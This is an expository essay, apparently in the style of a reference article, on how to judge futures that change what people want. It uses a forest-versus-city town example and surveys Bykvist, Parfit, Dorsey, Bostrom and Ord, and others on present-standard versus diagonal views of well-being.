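# Choosing Which Preferences to Have: How to Judge Futures in Which People Want Different Things

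## What the question is, and why the usual test of a good outcome fails

Some choices change what people want, which makes it hard to judge those choices by what people want. Suppose a town council can either keep a forest on the town's edge or let builders replace it with a dense city quarter. The townspeople are fond of the forest and don't care much for cities, but their tastes follow their surroundings. The inhabitants will therefore end up with what they want either way. People who live beside the forest will go on loving it if it stays, but if the quarter is built, the people who live there will love its streets and think of the old forest as damp and dull.

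It would be odd to conclude that the council can't choose wrongly. Many residents today would call the destruction of the forest a real loss, whatever future residents think. Those future residents would find this view as parochial as today's residents would find their great-grandparents' complaints about vanished grazing land. So is a future acceptable if its people have different preferences from ours and get what they prefer? And how could anyone reason about which preferences to aim for? These questions belong to ethics and to decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Economists discuss them under the term "endogenous preferences", which means preferences that depend on the policy or institution being evaluated.

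### Preferences and what satisfies them

A preference is an attitude that ranks one state of affairs above another, as when someone prefers the forest to the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are also subjective, meaning that they always belong to some agent, a person or a group. "The town prefers the forest" is therefore a different claim from "the forest is better", and someone can accept one and reject the other.

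A preference is satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives this as the standard account of desires too, and on that account the person need not even know. A woman who left the town thirty years ago and still wants the forest to stand has a satisfied preference as long as it stands. The philosopher Daniel Haybron, quoted in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023), warns against confusing preference satisfaction, which is a state of the world, with life satisfaction, which is an attitude. Today's residents may want the forest to be there in a hundred years. If the city replaces it, that preference is frustrated, even though by then nobody may be left to feel frustrated.

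A standpoint is the set of preferences someone uses to judge a future. The town has three: the preferences people hold now, those they or their successors would hold beside the forest, and those they would hold in the city.

A change of mind does not always create the kind of new standpoint that causes trouble. If the residents learn that most of the trees are rotten and likely to fall on the school, they may want the forest felled, but they still care about children and woods exactly as before. If a man's knees give out, he may no longer want the house by the forest path, but what he wants for its own sake hasn't changed. In both cases, the older, deeper wants provide a fixed standard for judging the change. The hard cases are those in which someone who loved wild places for their own sake comes to love crowds and noise for their own sake. News can also set off this kind of change. A woman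 who hears that her brother died in the forest may lose all pleasure in woods, though she has learned nothing about woods that her old tastes would have counted against them.

Some writers doubt that deep changes in preference happen. They think underlying preferences stay the same and only surface preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this view but rejects it, pointing out that many successful explanations of behaviour, such as those based on imitation, habit or parental influence, treat the underlying preferences as changing. In the town's case, one could say that everyone always wanted to feel at home, and that forest and city are two ways to achieve this. That probably describes some of the residents, but not the woman who moved away, since she wants the forest to stand even though it gives her no feeling of home.

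### Why "satisfy preferences" gives no answer

The usual test of a good outcome, in economics and in much of philosophy, is how well it satisfies people's preferences. Heathwood finds a version of this test in Plato, voiced by Socrates' opponent Callicles, but dates its rise to the twentieth century. The economist A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, but he wanted something he could measure, and money could measure those states only indirectly, through what people desire. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for him. Part of the test's appeal is that an official who applies it need not decide whether walking in woods is better than sitting in cafés.

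But the test requires a fixed set of preferences for comparing the options, and the council has none. The forest would best satisfy the preferences people have now. The preferences people will have depend on which option the council chooses, and each future would best satisfy the preferences people have in it, so whichever option the council chose would pass the test. To get further, the council has to pick a standpoint or a way of combining standpoints, and the instruction to satisfy preferences doesn't specify which.

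Economists have known about the gap for some time. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, trace the modern form of the worry to a 1971 article by C. C. von Weizsäcker. The standard welfare theorems assume fixed tastes and show when a market reaches Pareto optimality, a state in which no change could benefit one person without harming another. Von Weizsäcker thought the theorems survive more or less intact if tastes change for reasons unrelated to the economy, but he asked what optimality could mean if the economy itself changes them. Milton Friedman had defended the assumption of fixed wants as a division of labour, in which psychologists explain where wants come from and economists study their consequences. That seems reasonable for predicting the price of bread, but much less so for ranking two institutions when each would produce people who like it.

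Law offers the best-documented example. *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (Sunstein 1993) collects studies in which people value a thing more once they have a right to it. In one survey, people demanded about five times as much money to allow the destruction of trees in a park as they would pay to prevent it. Such surveys are an unreliable guide to behaviour, but experiments with real objects show the same effect. When people could choose between a mug and a chocolate bar, 56% took the chocolate. But 89% of people who were given the mug first refused to swap it for the chocolate, and only 10% of those given the chocolate first would swap it for the mug.

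These results don't show anyone turning from a forest-lover into a city-lover. Some of the explanations Sunstein considers, such as bargaining tactics or the extra wealth that comes from owning more, involve no change in preference, though he doubts that they account for everything. His conclusion requires only a modest effect. The state must give someone the right to clean air or the right to dirty it, and its choice will affect how much people care about clean air. Policy makers therefore can't first find out people's preferences and then satisfy them.

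Doing nothing doesn't avoid the choice either. If a government lets a railway emit smoke, it gives the railway a right to do so, because it will stop the neighbours from using force to prevent it. Similarly, if the town council leaves the forest alone, it is still making a decision about what people will come to love.

### Who chooses for whom

The problem arises in at least four settings, which differ in who chooses and who lives with the new preferences. In the most familiar, a person makes a choice that changes her own preferences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the examples of adopting a child and emigrating in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021). Someone lukewarm about children may expect to become devoted to a child once it arrives. The social psychologist Anat Bardi has found evidence that emigrants' values tend to move towards those of the country they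 join. L. A. Paul examines choices like these in her work on transformative experiences, which change what people value and which they cannot fully imagine beforehand.

Parents make choices for a child who has few settled preferences to consult. Albert and Hahnel mention piano lessons, which make a child more likely to grow up preferring classical concerts to rock concerts. The adult may well thank her parents for the lessons, but she might equally have thanked them for a drum kit if they had bought her one instead.

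A generation also chooses for the next one, through what it builds, teaches and uses up. Many of the people whose tastes will be affected don't exist yet, so nobody can ask them. If the town's building works take forty years, most of the people who will live in the future city haven't been born.

At the widest scale, a society, or a technology that spreads through it, shapes what everyone wants at once. Often nobody intends the result. Albert and Hahnel quote Jon Elster's image of a walker in a landscape whose contours shift as he moves, so that he can reach places that once lay above him without ever climbing. In the same way, a society could prefer each change at the time it makes it, yet end up somewhere its original members would have hated. Governments face a version of this problem whenever they intervene in people's lives, and Pettigrew extends it to societies that try to shape the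 far future of humanity.

### The attitude grid

A table from Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) makes it easier to see where the answers differ. Each row is a standpoint, each column is a possible life, and each cell shows how the person at that standpoint feels about that life. A positive number means they favour it, a negative number means they disfavour it, and zero means they are indifferent. Bykvist's own cases concern one person choosing a career or deciding whether to marry. For the town, the columns are the two futures, and an extra row shows people's attitudes now, before either future has begun.

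| Standpoint | Forest | City |
|---|---|---|
| People now | 8 | 2 |
| Future forest-dwellers | 8 | 1 |
| Future city-dwellers | 3 | 10 |

Each row shows what the people at one standpoint prefer. People now prefer the forest, 8 to 2. The forest-dwellers would prefer it slightly more strongly, 8 to 1, and the city-dwellers would prefer the city, 10 to 3. Every number is positive, so nobody in this story is miserable or dislikes the future they didn't get.

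The diagonal takes one number from each of the two future rows, the rating people would give the future they actually live in. The forest gets 8 and the city gets 10. So the forest is ahead in the row for now but behind on the diagonal, although both come from the same table and relate to satisfying preferences.

Bykvist makes some simplifying assumptions, which also apply to the town example. Each attitude concerns a whole future and keeps the same strength throughout. Anyone who wants to discount ignorant, incoherent or manipulated preferences has already done so. The council therefore can't dismiss the 10 on the ground that city-dwellers don't know what they are missing.

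### Can anyone compare an 8 with a 10?

The row for now favors the forest as long as people now rank it above the city, so 8 and 2 could be replaced with 800 and 7 without changing the verdict. The diagonal compares a number from one standpoint with a number from another, so its verdict depends on how the two rows are scaled relative to each other. If the city-dwellers' row is halved to 1.5 and 5, they still prefer the city by the same proportion, but the diagonal now gives 8 for the forest and 5 for the city, which reverses the verdict. Multiplying their row by any positive number below 0.8 has the same effect.

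People have long disputed whether there is a right size for the numbers in that row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to put numbers on strength of preference, but only on an interval scale, which leaves the zero point and the size of the unit open. Indifference can serve as the zero in the grid, but the unit remains open, and an observer could not tell from the city-dwellers' own choices whether to write 10 or 5.

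Money is a poor common unit for comparing people with different tastes in different futures, because the value people put on something can depend on whether they are asked to pay to keep it or to accept money for its loss. In one survey that Sunstein cites, hunters would pay $247 on average to prevent the loss of a duck habitat, but the same hunters, on the same day, demanded at least $1,044 to accept it.

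Bykvist admits that such comparisons are controversial but defends them. He points out that people make them all the time, as when they say that one person loves her partner more than another loves his. Some are easy and need no common unit, such as ranking a life that someone would favour above one that she would detest. For the rest, he proposes to measure how strongly a person favours something by the gap in her preferences between it and something she is indifferent to. Comparing two favourings then means comparing two such gaps, which anyone who compares strengths of preference across possible selves must already make sense of.

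This is a good reply to a rival who makes such comparisons under another name, but not to someone who refuses to make them at all, and it gives no way to measure the gaps. The easy comparisons won't settle the town's case either, because both numbers on the diagonal are positive. Sunstein thinks people overstate the difficulty of comparing utilities within one life. He may be right, but the town's case can be harder, since its future inhabitants may be different people from its present ones. The example assumes a common scale, so any doubt about that scale is also a doubt about a conclusion that depends on 10 being more than 8.

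### The answers on offer

People who hold the present-standard view judge every future by the preferences held now, so they keep the forest. Those who hold the diagonal view ask how much the people in each future would favour it while living there, so they build the city. On the debit view, a frustrated preference counts against an outcome, while creating a new preference and satisfying it adds nothing. Pettigrew would weigh past, present and future preferences together, with some freedom over how much weight each gets. Other philosophers look for a deeper preference that survives the change, such as one about which outlook to have. Objectivists ask which life is more worth wanting, whatever anyone in the grid wants. Still others give much weight to whether people approve of the change afterwards, or to what caused it.

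## Judging every future by the preferences we have now

On the present-standard view, the council should keep the forest, because the people choosing rate it at 8 and the city at 2. The city-dwellers' opinion of their streets would matter only as far as people now care about it. This can look stubborn, since hardly anyone living in the city would miss the trees if the council built it.

### Wanting something whether or not one goes on wanting it

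People want some things only on the condition that they will still want them later. A woman who plans to go to concerts next winter probably wants to go only if she will still like the music. Bykvist describes a bachelor who wants to be married only if he would still favour being married once he was a husband. If he learns that he wouldn't, he stops wanting to marry, and his present preferences no longer conflict with his future ones. Bykvist guesses that many people see marriage this way today.

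Ideals can apply even to futures in which we no longer hold them. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she would favour it later. Bykvist also wants to be honest and healthy in the future, and this preference applies even to a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. Knowing that he would no longer mind lying would do little to comfort him now. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit quotes a passage from Proust whose narrator dreads losing his friends, and dreads even more that he will one day feel no grief at having lost them.

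The best argument for the present-standard view is that a person with an unconditional preference has already considered the future in which she no longer cares, and she ranks it low partly for that reason.

The town's residents have both sorts of preference. One who wants the forest as a pleasant place to spend Sunday might accept a city full of cafés, provided she would enjoy them by then, but her neighbour, who thinks the old trees are worth keeping, would not. The grid already allows for this, because the 8 and the 2 measure attitudes to whole futures, including the tastes and pleasures of the people in them. If today's residents care a great deal about their successors' happiness, the 2 already includes that concern.

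### Arneson's pill

A thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson clearly shows the view's appeal. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He is then offered a pill that would raise his lifetime well-being but immediately remove all these desires, leaving him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The example would work about as well if the pill left him with one easily satisfied obsession, such as reading about science all day and living on his savings.

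Most of the usual objections don't apply to this case. Nobody deceives Arneson, since he really would be doing the things he enjoyed. He isn't escaping from misery, because his present life is happy. We can suppose that he gains more satisfaction than he loses through the frustration of his old desires. If Sam's grief is the problem, Sam can take a similar pill. So anyone who thinks the best life is simply the one with the most satisfaction has to recommend the pill. John Rawls called people who would accept such offers "bare persons", because they would abandon any attachment for one that promised more satisfaction overall.

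On the present-standard view, Arneson should refuse the pill. He loves Sam, and although the pill would give him satisfied desires, he would lose Sam.

Arneson isn't neglecting a future preference if he refuses the pill, because he will want to read about science all day only if he takes it. A defender of the pill might compare him to a boy who won't brush his teeth, but the boy will want sound teeth in twenty years whether he brushes or not.

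### Choices that supply their own reasons

The philosopher Dale Dorsey has built a principle on this difference. *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change* (Heathwood, 2024) examines the case Dorsey relies on. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests or take a drug that will make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks she ought to become an astronaut. He argues that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only when someone performs the act. Faith's future contentment as a pilot depends on taking the drug, so it can't be a reason to take it.

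On the same principle, the council should keep the forest. The city-dwellers' love of the city would exist only if the council built it, so it can't count in favour of building. The residents' present love of the forest does count, because it exists whatever the council does. Dorsey's view is somewhat wider than the present-standard view, since he also counts past preferences and any future ones that will exist whichever option is chosen.

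Dorsey accepts that Faith would be just as well off as a pilot. Heathwood asks how self-interest can then favour one option over the other. He also thinks the example biases us against the pilot option: people dislike mind-altering drugs, Faith's ambition is an old one, and going into space seems a greater achievement than staying in the Air Force. So he first replaces the drug with ordinary reflection. Suppose Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it a little longer. By Dorsey's principle, she would apparently be making a mistake if she kept thinking, which is hard to believe.

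Heathwood then gives a case without the other distractions. A man called Riesen has to paint his new house white or gray. He prefers white, but he would prefer gray if he thought about it longer, and he will always be glad of whichever color he picks. Heathwood concludes that Riesen has no more reason to choose white now than to think longer and choose gray.

That seems right, but it is only a weak objection to the present-standard view, because a preference about house paint is nearly always conditional. Riesen wants white walls because he expects to like looking at them, so by his present preferences a gray house he likes is about as good as a white house he likes. Someone who holds the view can therefore agree with Heathwood about the house and still tell Arneson to refuse the pill.

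The version in which Faith thinks longer is more awkward for this view. If her wish to go into space is an unconditional ideal, the view gives her a reason to avoid even calm and well-informed reflection that might lead her to give it up. Most people would also like their ideals to survive reflection, and that wish would count in favor of reflecting. But a fanatic may have no such wish, and then the view gives him no reason to keep thinking.

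### What "actual preferences" means

Heathwood quotes a formula from Henry Sidgwick that states the view precisely. According to the formula, a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of everything he could do. This corrects for his ignorance, but the standard for every future is still what he would desire in the present.

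Bykvist discusses a similar view, which he calls the actualist approach. On this approach, a life is good for a person if and only if she favours it in the actual world, and better for her than another life if and only if she prefers it to the other in the actual world. The implications depend on how one interprets "actual".

Suppose "actual preferences" refers to whichever preferences turn out to exist. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. The philosopher's life is then best for him only if he leads it, because if he became a fiddler, his actual preferences would favor the fiddler's life. The town would be in the same position, since the people in each future would prefer that future.

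One of Bykvist's two objections to this reading is that it implies a life could be better for someone even though it would not be better for her if she led it. He imagines an unmarried person who prefers marriage but would prefer to be single once she married. On this reading, marriage is better for her while she is single but would no longer be better for her if she married.

His other objection is that a theory meant to guide the philosopher's choice would require him to know which option he will take before he can work out which is best. But if he already believes he will go to Oxford, he has nothing left to decide. If he believes he won't go, Oxford is no longer a serious possibility for him, so he has no reason to deliberate about it either.

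One possible repair is to call an option right if it would be at least as good as the alternatives once someone took it. Bykvist points out that neither option passes this test in the marriage case. Both options pass in the town's case, so the test doesn't help the council choose between them.

On the other reading, "actual" preferences are the ones we in fact have, and we judge every possible future by them, whatever people in that future would want. This rigid form is the present-standard view when "we" means the people now choosing. Its verdict no longer depends on what the council chooses, so the council can deliberate normally.

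Bykvist objects that, on this view, people's lives are judged by an outlook that isn't theirs. Suppose a couple wonder which of two lives would have been better for a child they never conceived. The child has no actual preferences, and the couple's preferences can't settle how well the child would have fared. A similar problem arises for people who do exist. A woman's actual preferences determine how good another life would have been for her, no matter how much her character would have changed in it. Preference theories are attractive largely because they let each person's own outlook determine what is good for her, and the rigid form gives that up.

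Suppose we change the grid so that future forest-dwellers would loathe the damp and rate their own lives at −6, while people now, knowing this, still rate the forest future at 8. The present-standard verdict would stay the same. A more sympathetic council would have lowered its rating of 8, but the view doesn't require the council to be sympathetic.

This refutes the view as an account of what makes a life good for the person living it, but the view does better as an account of what present people have reason to aim for. The council can admit that the city-dwellers would have excellent lives and still prefer the forest, much as a father can admit that his daughter would be happy in a sect and still hope she doesn't join. Dorsey similarly separates the two questions when he grants that Faith would be equally well off as a pilot. But once they are separated, the view gives no grounds for criticizing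 a council that doesn't care how future people fare.

The word "now" also raises a difficulty. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom considers the related doctrine that only a person's most recent desires have ethical weight. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of the person's desires is the most recent, so in principle someone could escape an obligation by travelling fast enough. This problem doesn't arise for a single person acting on her own desires at the moment of choice, and it is negligible for a town council. But it is a reason to doubt that "held now" could be a basic ethical category for a population spread across great distances.

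### Does enough change put someone else in one's place?

Perhaps our present preferences have authority because a person who changed enough would be somebody else. In that case, the contented reader of science magazines wouldn't be Arneson, and the reader's satisfactions couldn't compensate Arneson any more than a stranger's could.

Parfit's work on personal identity gives this idea some support. He contrasts two views of what it is to remain the same person. On the Simple View, a future person either is me or isn't, and this is a deep fact beyond any facts about memory or character. On the Complex View, identity consists in continuities of body and mind. Psychological continuity rests on direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and these vary in number and strength. Parfit compares a person to a nation. Once historians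 know which institutions and peoples continued through the Norman Conquest, they have no further fact to discover about whether the old nation survived. Someone who accepts the Complex View may find it natural to describe a changed life as a series of selves.

Parfit's main example is a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her to agree. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well consider herself still bound to the young man she married. He distinguishes this case from that of a smoker who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes, because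 addiction impairs the smoker's judgement, while the older Russian may be thinking perfectly clearly.

The example is moving, but it supports only part of the present-standard view. The connections between earlier and later selves weaken by degrees, so they seem to justify giving a later self somewhat less weight. That is closer to Pettigrew's weighting of different selves than to ignoring the later self. Parfit says the Complex View makes such moral conclusions more plausible but does not entail them.

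Loss of identity does not explain the ordinary cases either. If Bykvist became lazier and less honest, he would presumably keep his memories and most of his character, yet he now wants to avoid becoming that man. Bostrom and Ord (2006) give the opposite case in *The Reversal Test*. Children's minds change profoundly as they mature, but nobody thinks that growing up is bad for them. So the size of a change does not determine whether it is bad.

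A worse problem for the council is that if a changed person really is someone else, his preferences matter in the way other people's do. Parfit's Russian wife may feel she has obligations to two different men, and her duty to the younger doesn't cancel her duty to the older. Most of the town's future inhabitants will literally be other people, and that is no reason to disregard what they want. At most, the argument from identity explains why a self-interested Arneson might refuse the pill.

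### The charge of status quo bias

The residents' great-grandparents, who complained about losing grazing land, could also have applied the present-standard view. They would have kept the pasture, and today's residents would have had no forest to love. A society that prized rank and obedience could have used the same view to justify preventing its descendants from valuing equality.

A defender of this view has two replies, and both are uncomfortable. If she lets each generation judge by its own preferences, our ancestors would have been right to prevent us from having our values, and we should be glad they failed. If she applies our preferences to every period, our ancestors would have been wrong by a standard they neither knew nor shared, and our descendants will be able to judge us the same way.

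Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about intelligence. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of what we now value in thinking and feeling. So if we can't see what would be good about a very different life, that is only weak evidence that nothing would be.

They define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They find better evidence for it in a survey of Californian electricity customers than in experiments with mugs and chocolate like those Sunstein cites, where people may simply grow fond of what they own. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2%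 chose their existing service and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose their existing service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect the bias. Someone who thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would be bad should ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she thinks it would, she should explain why the present value can't be improved on. Most values of a continuous parameter are not local optima, meaning points from which a small step either way makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. If she can't explain why it is, she has reason to suspect bias.

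The town could apply the test to how much people care about wild places compared with streets. A resident who fears that her successors will care less about forests should consider whether it would also be bad if they cared more. If she would welcome that, she passes. If she objects to both changes, she has to explain why the mixture of tastes the town happens to have today should be the best one.

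Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible explanations. Evolution may have tuned the parameter, the transition may be too hard, or the risk may outweigh the likely gain. A person may also hold that benefits matter only when they go to people who will exist whether or not the change is made. The residents could argue that the transition is too hard, since those who love the forest would have to live through forty years of building. But that hardship would end, while the new tastes might last for centuries. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. This gives the residents a better defence, since turning a town of forest-lovers into a town of city-lovers may well be a very large change, as the one made by Arneson's pill certainly is.

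Dorsey (2010) identified a status quo bias in preferences themselves, since people tend to come to prefer what they are likely to get. The residents love the forest partly because they grew up beside it, so their 8 is hardly an impartial judgment of forests and cities. But the city-dwellers' 10 would have a similar origin. Dorsey's point is therefore a reason to deny the present row any special authority, but not a reason to prefer another row.

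Nebel (2015) gives the best reply to the charge in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. He first argues that people who think reasons come only from preferences can't plausibly call status quo bias irrational. More information wouldn't always remove the bias, since researchers have found it where people seemed to know the relevant facts about every option. A theorist could stipulate that ideally rational people ignore which option is the status quo, but that would assume the conclusion. It also isn't obviously arbitrary to treat what exists now as special, because "now" depends on the speaker's position in much the way "I" does, and few people think it irrational to care whether something is good for oneself.

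Bostrom and Ord can answer this because they apply their test to ethical judgements about consequences, not to mere likings. Their charge therefore works only if present preferences can be mistaken about something, and many defenders of the present-standard view would deny that they can.

For those who think some things are valuable whatever anyone prefers, Nebel draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children, but the new children don't make up for the loss of the others. If existing ways of life are valuable in a similar way, someone can object to changing them in either direction and still pass the reversal test. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because other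 reasons may outweigh the reason to preserve.

Cohen's principle also gives a sensible account of the great-grandparents. If their pastoral life was valuable, they had a reason to protect it, but the reason may not have been strong enough to justify preventing everything that came later. Accepting the principle, however, means giving up part of the present-standard view. The principle protects existing things that are valuable, whether or not present people prefer them, and does not protect a cruel custom that everyone likes. Once the city quarter was built, the principle would also stop counting against it and, if the quarter was worth having, would give people a reason to preserve its streets.

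## Judging each future by the preferences of the people in it

On the diagonal view, the council should build the city, by 10 to 8. The comparison excludes the 2 that today's residents give the city and the 3 that city-dwellers would give the forest. Bykvist argues for this view mostly by elimination. He shows that two attractive principles about preferences and well-being contradict each other, and then that most ways of escaping the contradiction have absurd implications.

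### Two choosers with opposite troubles

Bykvist's philosopher can teach in Oxford or play the fiddle in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he takes up. The unmarried person, by contrast, will prefer the life she didn't choose. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short and wish she were single. If she stays single, she will keep her easier standards and wish she were married. Because their later preferences depend on what they choose, neither can decide by asking which life they will end up preferring.

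Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, pointed out that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept of it at another. Bykvist thinks it is a mistake to respond in the obvious way, by looking for a single vantage point from which to judge both lives. His argument depends on a distinction between preferring and favouring.

Most people prefer not having a headache to having one. They dislike having a headache, but few feel more than neutral about not having one. Preferring is a comparison, whereas favouring something means being positively disposed towards it: wanting to bring it about, being glad of it, seeing it in a good light. In each row of the grid, the order of the numbers represents preferences and their signs represent favourings.

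### Two principles that can't both be true

Under Bykvist's first principle, World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. Under his second, Dominance, one life is better for someone than another if she would prefer it to the other whichever of the two she led.

Dominance looks very safe. It applies only when both possible selves agree, so it has no implications for the philosopher or the unmarried person, whose preferences depend on what they choose. But the two principles conflict in the following case. Bykvist gives only the numbers, which fit a woman who would become listless about everything if she married, but would still think marriage the better state.

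| Standpoint | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 0 | −2 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

If she married, she would be indifferent to her married life, so World-Bound Well-Being implies that life isn't good for her. If she stayed single, she would favour her single life, so that life is good for her. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so married life is not better for her than single life.

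But she prefers married life in both rows, by 0 to −2 and by 8 to 6. By Dominance, it is therefore better for her, which contradicts the claim that it is not better.

The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and the sign of each number, so it doesn't depend on comparing the strength of her feelings in one life with their strength in the other. Someone who doubts that a 10 in one row can be more than an 8 in another still has to give up one of the two principles.

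### Why Bykvist gives up Dominance

Economists, and philosophers who think like them, would rather give up the first principle. They distrust claims that a life is good in itself and prefer to say only that one life is better than another. Bykvist replies with a case in which such comparisons leave out how much a man would like or dislike his life. If the man chose the first of two lives, he would loathe both, at −20 each, and if he chose the second, he would love both, at 20 each. Either way, he would be indifferent between them. If only his comparisons count, the two lives are equally good for him, even though he would loathe living the first and love living the second.

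Dominance can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose the philosopher has a third option, farming. As a philosopher he would rank farming first, then philosophy, then fiddling. As a fiddler he would rank philosophy first, then fiddling, then farming. As a farmer he would rank fiddling first, then farming, then philosophy. The philosopher and the fiddler both prefer philosophy to fiddling, so by Dominance philosophy is better for him. The fiddler and the farmer both prefer fiddling to farming, so fiddling is better than farming. But the farmer and the philosopher both prefer farming to philosophy, so farming is better than philosophy. Each of his possible selves has a coherent ranking, yet every life is worse for him than one of the others, so he has no best option.

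Someone could try to keep both principles by saying that a life is good only relative to some set of attitudes. Bykvist treats this as a last resort. The woman already knows how each of her possible selves would rank the lives, and she wants to know which life is better for her.

He also considers valuing each life by adding up the ratings that every possible self would give it. But then both lives of the man who would either loathe or love everything total zero, because his two selves' ratings cancel out. Irrelevant options can also change the ranking. Suppose a person's selves in two possible lives both rate the first life at 0 and the second at 20. The second is clearly better. If we add a third possible life, in which she would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5, the first wins by 50 to 45 because of the preferences of a self she would become in neither life.

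Bykvist concludes that each possible self should have a say only about the life it leads. A life someone would favour while leading it is better for her than one she would be indifferent to, which is better than one she would disfavour. Of two lives she would favour, the one she would favour more is better. He had already concluded in an earlier article, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she ought to do for her own sake.

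Bykvist represents a case like the unmarried person's with ratings of −2 for married life if she marries and 6 for single life if she doesn't, so on this view she should stay single. That answer stays the same whatever she does, unlike one based on the preferences she turns out to have.

### Regret

While single, she would rate marriage at 8, so she would spend her life thinking she had missed something better. Surely that should count against being single.

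Bykvist tries out a theory that starts with how strongly a person favours the life she leads and subtracts the gap between her rating of that life and her rating of the one she would rank highest. Suppose she would rate her own life at 5 whichever of two lives she led. If she led the first, she would rate the second no higher than 5, but if she led the second, she would rate the first at 10. The first life then scores 5 and the second 0. The theory has some appeal as a way to break ties, since she would like both lives equally but regret only the second.

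But a longing for the impossible can distort the calculation. Suppose a woman would be indifferent to one life and would favour another at 20, and would prefer the second whichever she led. If in the second life she would also rate some blissful third life at 100, even one that nobody could give her, her regret would be 80. The second life would then score 20 − 80 = −60, even though she would strongly favour it.

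Bykvist's more important objection is that the theory counts regret twice. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie gave the example of a man who is content with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book that expressed his best ideas. The regret clearly matters to how well his life goes. But the numbers in the grid measure attitudes to whole lives, and this man's whole life includes the regret. If he still rates it at 5, he has already taken the regret into account.

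Bykvist also denies that missing a preferred life is bad for someone even if it causes her no painful feelings. A person with the best life she can imagine still goes without the second best and the third best, and it would be odd to call that bad for her. Even if only better lives count, he can't see what harm their absence does, since "the absence of a good does not make a bad." On his view, the city-dwellers' score stays at 10 even though they live without the forest, which they would rate at 3.

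The reply about double counting is convincing as long as the numbers include everything a person feels about her life. The numbers in the grid do, because Bykvist defines them that way. Outside the grid, someone who asks a city-dweller how much she likes her life may hear about her flat and her friends. He would have to ask separately whether she thinks she should have lived elsewhere.

McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts the view in its broadest form. When a choice will create one of two possible future selves who would disagree about it, he thinks prudence requires creating the one who would be better off. He is unsure how to measure that. In one of Bykvist's examples, a man would prefer being married whether or not he married, but he would hate his life if he married and love it if he stayed single. Bykvist finds it obvious that the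 man should stay single. McKerlie suspects that this judgment may rest on a belief that comparative preferences have no weight against simply liking or loathing a life.

McKerlie's distinction is useful because someone could accept one part of the view without the other. They could agree that the council should judge each future by how well its own inhabitants would live, but measure this by their pleasure or achievements rather than by their preferences. The example also doesn't show that comparative preferences have no weight. If a man would hate one life and love the other, giving his preference for marriage a small weight wouldn't change the verdict. It would matter only in close cases, such as when he would love both lives equally.

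### What the diagonal view implies for the town

If Bykvist is right about well-being, people who want different things from us and get them can live as well as we do, or better, however much we dislike their way of life. The view also gives a sensible result in the forest case, which was a problem for the present-standard view. People living beside the forest would come to loathe the damp and rate their lives at −6, so a council that looked at the diagonal would not choose that future for them just because the council itself likes trees.

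The view also does not favour change for its own sake. If the city-dwellers would rate their lives at 7, the council should keep the forest.

Bykvist's own claims don't fully cover the council's decision. He compares possible lives of one person, while the town's two futures would probably contain different people. On the debit view, satisfying the city-dwellers' new tastes would add nothing to the value of the city. He also assumes that the lives are equally worth wanting apart from anyone's attitude to them. A councillor could accept everything he says about well-being and still vote to keep the forest, because she thinks old forests have value beyond what they do for people.

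### People who live through the change

In the grid, the forest and the city are alternatives, but if building the city takes forty years, some residents will live first in one and then in the other. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, extends his view to a single life in which attitudes change. His example, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is a man who in youth favours his adventurous life and thinks little of the quiet old age ahead of him. When he is old, he favours the quiet life and thinks less of the adventures.

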